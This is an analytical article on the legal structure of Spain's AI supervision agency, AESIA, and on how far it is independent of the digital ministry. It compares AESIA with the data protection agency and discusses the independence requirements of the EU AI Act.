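AESIA's statute, as published by the BOE, gives the agency its own legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and run its own offices. It also provides for technical independence, which means the agency's experts can reach their findings on technical grounds. But it offers the agency's leaders little protection from ministers' orders, or from losing their jobs over decisions ministers dislike.

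Article 1 attaches AESIA to the digital ministry and gives it powers to carry out programmes of central government policy. Article 8 defines autonomy narrowly, as the ability to manage its available resources to meet agreed objectives. Under the same article, "technical independence" rests on the training, specialisation, professionalism and individual responsibility of the staff.

Article 8 also says that AESIA will act "con plena autonomía" (with full autonomy) in carrying out its functions. This is the broadest promise in the statute, but the article does not bar ministers from giving the agency instructions. Article 9 gives firmer protection by making decisions of the president, the board or the director final within the administration, except in tax matters. A company that objects to a decision therefore has to go to court and cannot ask the minister to overturn it.

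That protects a decision once AESIA has made it. The ministry's influence comes earlier, through the people who run the agency:

- Under Article 12, the Secretary of State is the president.
- Under Article 13, the president calls board meetings and issues the "resolutions and directives" that the agency's work requires.
- Under Article 23, the director answers to the president.
- Under Article 24, the director manages the agency in line with guidelines set by the ministry.
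- Under Article 16, the board appoints and removes the director on the president's proposal.

The articles on the president and the board do not mention decisions in individual cases. The director holds any power that the statute does not expressly give to someone else, so most of these decisions are probably his. But Article 13 does not exclude individual cases from the president's directives.

AESIA's board cannot appoint a director its president has not proposed, or dismiss one she wants to keep. The statute's articles on the director set no fixed term, although the founding plan mentions five years, and list no grounds for removal. The board followed the appointment rule when it changed directors in December 2025. González Veracruz signed as Secretary of State, not as president of AESIA, when the BOE published the notice of Gago's appointment. This is a formality, but it illustrates how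 closely the two posts overlap.

The ministry also has influence over AESIA's plans and money. The board proposes AESIA's annual objectives, and the ministry approves them. The digital and finance ministries jointly approve the agency's multi-year management contract. Until AESIA has a budget approved by law, its spending comes out of the ministry's budget. The annual report that the president sends to parliament also goes through the ministry.

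### Five votes out of nine

The Governing Board has nine votes under Article 15.

| Seat | Votes | How the holder gets it |
|---|---|---|
| President | 1 | Comes with the post of Secretary of State |
| Director | 1 | The board appoints the director on the president's proposal |
| Digital ministry | 4 | The digital minister names officials of at least deputy director-general rank |
| Finance ministry | 1 | The digital minister names an official of the same minimum rank |
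| Industry ministry | 1 | The digital minister names an official of the same minimum rank |
| Outside expert | 1 | Two advisory bodies propose a candidate and the digital minister names them |

The board decides by a simple majority of the members present or represented. The president and the four members from her ministry have five of the nine votes, so they can pass any measure even if all the others oppose it. They can also meet without the others, because the quorum is the president, the board's non-voting secretary and half of the eight ordinary members. If one of the four were absent and unrepresented, the remaining eight votes could split evenly, and Article 18 would then give the president the casting vote.

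The digital minister formally names all eight ordinary members, including the director, whose seat comes with the job, and the expert, the only one from outside the government. González Veracruz would probably start with six votes in a real dispute, because the director also answers to her. The finance and industry members represent other parts of the government.

The four officials do not necessarily vote as they are told. Career civil servants hold posts of this rank in Spain, and they may have strong professional views. But they sit on the board "in representation" of the ministry, and the minister or Secretary of State above them can remove them from their posts.

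Ministry reorganisations have probably tightened this control. The statute still refers to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, which the government split in November 2023. The new economy ministry could have received some of the four seats, but esmartcity (2023) described them as belonging to the digital ministry. One of their first holders, Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, was a deputy director-general in the Secretary of State's office. Casadomo (2025) reported in February that the board had six ministry representatives, an AI expert and the director, besides its president. The balance of votes was therefore the same under González Veracruz as when the agency began.

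AESIA also has an internal Control Commission, which checks its finances and whether it works impartially, objectively and independently. The board elects the commission's three members from its own ranks, on the president's proposal. They cannot have management duties in the agency, but all three could be officials of González Veracruz's ministry.

### What does the AI Act require?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties. Each country must give its authorities enough money, technical resources and qualified staff, but otherwise decides how many to have and how to organise them.

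The article does not specify who may lead an authority, how long they serve or who can dismiss them, so it does not expressly bar a minister or a Secretary of State from leading one. Under Spanish law, the government consists only of the prime minister, deputy prime ministers and ministers, so a Secretary of State is not a member. That makes little practical difference, because the cabinet appoints her and can remove her at any time.

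The origins of the AI Act also favour a lenient reading of its independence requirement. Market surveillance comes from product safety law, and government departments have long carried it out. The constitutional lawyer Jove Villares (2025) notes in *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* that the main job of these authorities is to check the quality of a product, and that the protection of rights follows from it. The Spanish government evidently thought a department could meet the standard. Its AI bill would have made the insurance directorate a market surveillance authority and González Veracruz's directorate for AI a notifying authority. Article 70 requires both kinds of authority to be independent.

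But "independently" must rule something out. If she told the director to drop a case because it embarrassed the government, AESIA would no longer be using its powers independently or impartially. Article 70 is most naturally read as allowing her to be president but forbidding her to use the post in that way. This is a weak protection, since political pressure is hard to prove and a director who anticipates it may drop a case without being told to.

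A stricter reading draws on a 2010 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice against Germany (case C-518/07). German state governments supervised the authorities that monitored private companies' use of personal data. The court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the authorities' independence. It treated independence as a means of effective and reliable supervision, and Jove Villares argues that this reasoning also applies to AI. AESIA would probably fail if the court applied the same test to it.

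There is good reason to doubt that the German ruling extends to Article 70 of the AI Act, because it depended on a law that required "complete independence", a phrase Article 70 does not use. The Act sets a higher standard only for certain high-risk systems, mainly in policing, migration, border control, justice and elections. Article 74(8) reserves their supervision for data protection authorities or bodies set up under equivalent conditions. This separate rule would add little if Article 70 already required the same protection everywhere.

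### How Spain protects its data protection agency

The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD) is an independent administrative authority, a legal category for public bodies that regulate or supervise without government direction. Its statute, which the AEPD (2026) quoted in a legal report on a draft of the AI bill, makes it fully independent of the government, other public administrations and business. Neither its staff nor the members of its governing bodies may ask for or accept instructions from anyone.

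The head of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) is harder to remove than AESIA's director. Under Organic Law 3/2018, the government proposes a candidate after a public call for applications, and a committee of the Congress of Deputies must approve the candidate. The term is five years, renewable once. The cabinet can end it early only for reasons listed in the law, such as a serious breach of duty or a criminal conviction.

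Politics still influences the choice of the AEPD's head, since the government picks the candidate and parties negotiate over the votes. But because of these safeguards, the head can fine a ministry's supplier or criticise a minister and expect to stay in office. AESIA's director depends on the continued support of a politician who can propose his removal without citing a reason from a fixed list.

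The difference has a constitutional basis, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection but has no such rule for AI. However, AESIA also has to protect fundamental rights, so its practical need for independence is similar even if the legal duty is weaker.

### When the government uses the AI

The arrangement is most awkward when AESIA has to assess the government's own systems. Article 25 of the statute creates a department for AI in public administration. It reports on pilot projects by ministries and other public bodies, and evaluates their decision-making algorithms for bias, transparency and accountability. AESIA's planned evaluation of the state-backed ALIA models raises the same problem.

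Suppose the digital ministry, which also runs the civil service, used AI to screen applicants for government jobs, and AESIA's experts found that the system ranked women unfairly low. Article 8 would support their right to reach that finding. The director would take the next step, but he or she answers to González Veracruz, the Secretary of State, who works for the minister responsible for the system. Article 14 allows González Veracruz to delegate her powers in the case to the director or the secretary general, but she could take them back.

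The ministry could not reverse a formal AESIA decision on appeal, but a court could review it. Delay would be a greater danger than an openly biased ruling, because rejected applicants would find it harder to challenge a report that never appeared. Other bodies could still look into the matter. Applicants could complain to the data protection agency, and the AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request documentation on high-risk systems.

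The draft bill that the AEPD reviewed would have made such cases easier to find. It required central government bodies to report information on their AI systems and to appoint an AI delegate to coordinate compliance. The AEPD asked for clearer rules on who would compile the inventory of systems and how independent the delegates would be. The draft also required the supervisory authority to propose disciplinary action against public employees when there was enough evidence. In this example, AESIA would have had to propose such action against officials of the ministry whose representatives control its board.

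### What González Veracruz has said

She does not discuss independence in the notices she signed on the change of director, and the ministry's announcements of AESIA's offices and of Gago's appointment do not quote her on it. These documents do not show whether she considers her two roles compatible or whether she has intervened in a case. Her presidency is not evidence of her opinion, because it comes with her post.

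### Criticisms and the case for staying close to policy

The AEPD made the most detailed objections. The draft bill would have allowed AESIA to coordinate the other authorities, help them with technical work and process cases for them under agreements. AESIA would also have collected annual reports on their staff and money, run the only anonymous reporting channel and acted in serious incidents. The AEPD argued that an independent authority could not let AESIA coordinate it or rely on AESIA for resources. It asked for exemptions from most of these provisions and for its own anonymous channel.

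However, the authorities still need someone to coordinate them. Jove Villares gives the example of a system that passes AESIA's checks but breaks data protection law. He also points out that AI is AESIA's whole purpose, while for the other authorities it is an additional task, which makes AESIA a natural coordinator. The draft already made decisions of the authorities' joint commission non-binding on independent bodies, which the AEPD welcomed.

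The AEPD was also arguing for its own budget. It had estimated that its new duties under the first draft would cost 3 million euros, including 31 posts and 7 support posts, and it asked for another 450,000 euros for seven posts under the revised text. This interest does not undermine its argument. The government's impact assessment put the cost of the bill at zero, partly because other authorities could turn to AESIA for technical help. That help would be formally voluntary, but an authority without money for its own experts would have little choice but to use it.

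Jove Villares criticises a similar arrangement at the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and is part of the European Commission. He considers it a bad precedent that the EU does not hold the office to the standard of independence it imposes on national authorities. His criticism is of the AI Office, but his concern about placing a supervisor inside the executive also applies to AESIA. A defender of AESIA could reply that EU lawmakers knowingly gave important enforcement work to a body without full independence because they valued expertise and a direct link to policy.

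The best argument for AESIA's structure is that a Secretary of State can use what the agency learns from companies to improve the rules, and can persuade other ministries to cooperate. She can also answer to parliament for the agency's performance, whereas voters have little influence over an independent regulator. A small new agency may need her political support to get staff and money.

AESIA can also easily arrange joint work with other parts of the government. On 29 September 2026, it and the government's delegation in Galicia held a training day on AI for police trainers, under a school safety plan that reaches more than 150,000 pupils, according to Código Cero's *AESIA e Delegação do Goberno impulsan a formación en IA* (2026).

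These benefits are real, but most do not require the Secretary of State to be president. An independent agency could run the same training and send her its findings, and the ministry could keep a seat on the board. Her presidency is easier to defend while AESIA mainly gives advice, but the conflict of interest will matter more once the agency can fine companies and order public bodies to change their systems.

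### Would the Spanish AI bill have changed the structure?

The draft reviewed by the AEPD would have expanded AESIA's role without making it more independent. The AEPD's summary of the draft's 37 articles lists no change to AESIA's president, its board or how the agency appoints its director.

The government gave the most sensitive work to other bodies. AESIA does not meet the conditions of Article 74(8), so the draft bill assigned police and border systems to the data protection authorities. The AEPD suggested that bodies already supervising data in criminal justice take over the police systems, and the final bill largely followed this advice. AESIA kept fields such as employment and education, where decisions can also do serious harm and public bodies may be both users and employers.

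The cabinet could probably make AESIA more independent without a new AI bill, by amending the agency's statute with another royal decree. It could appoint a president from outside the ministry, give the director a fixed term and ban instructions in individual cases. A later cabinet could reverse these changes just as easily, so protection as durable as the AEPD's would require an act of parliament.
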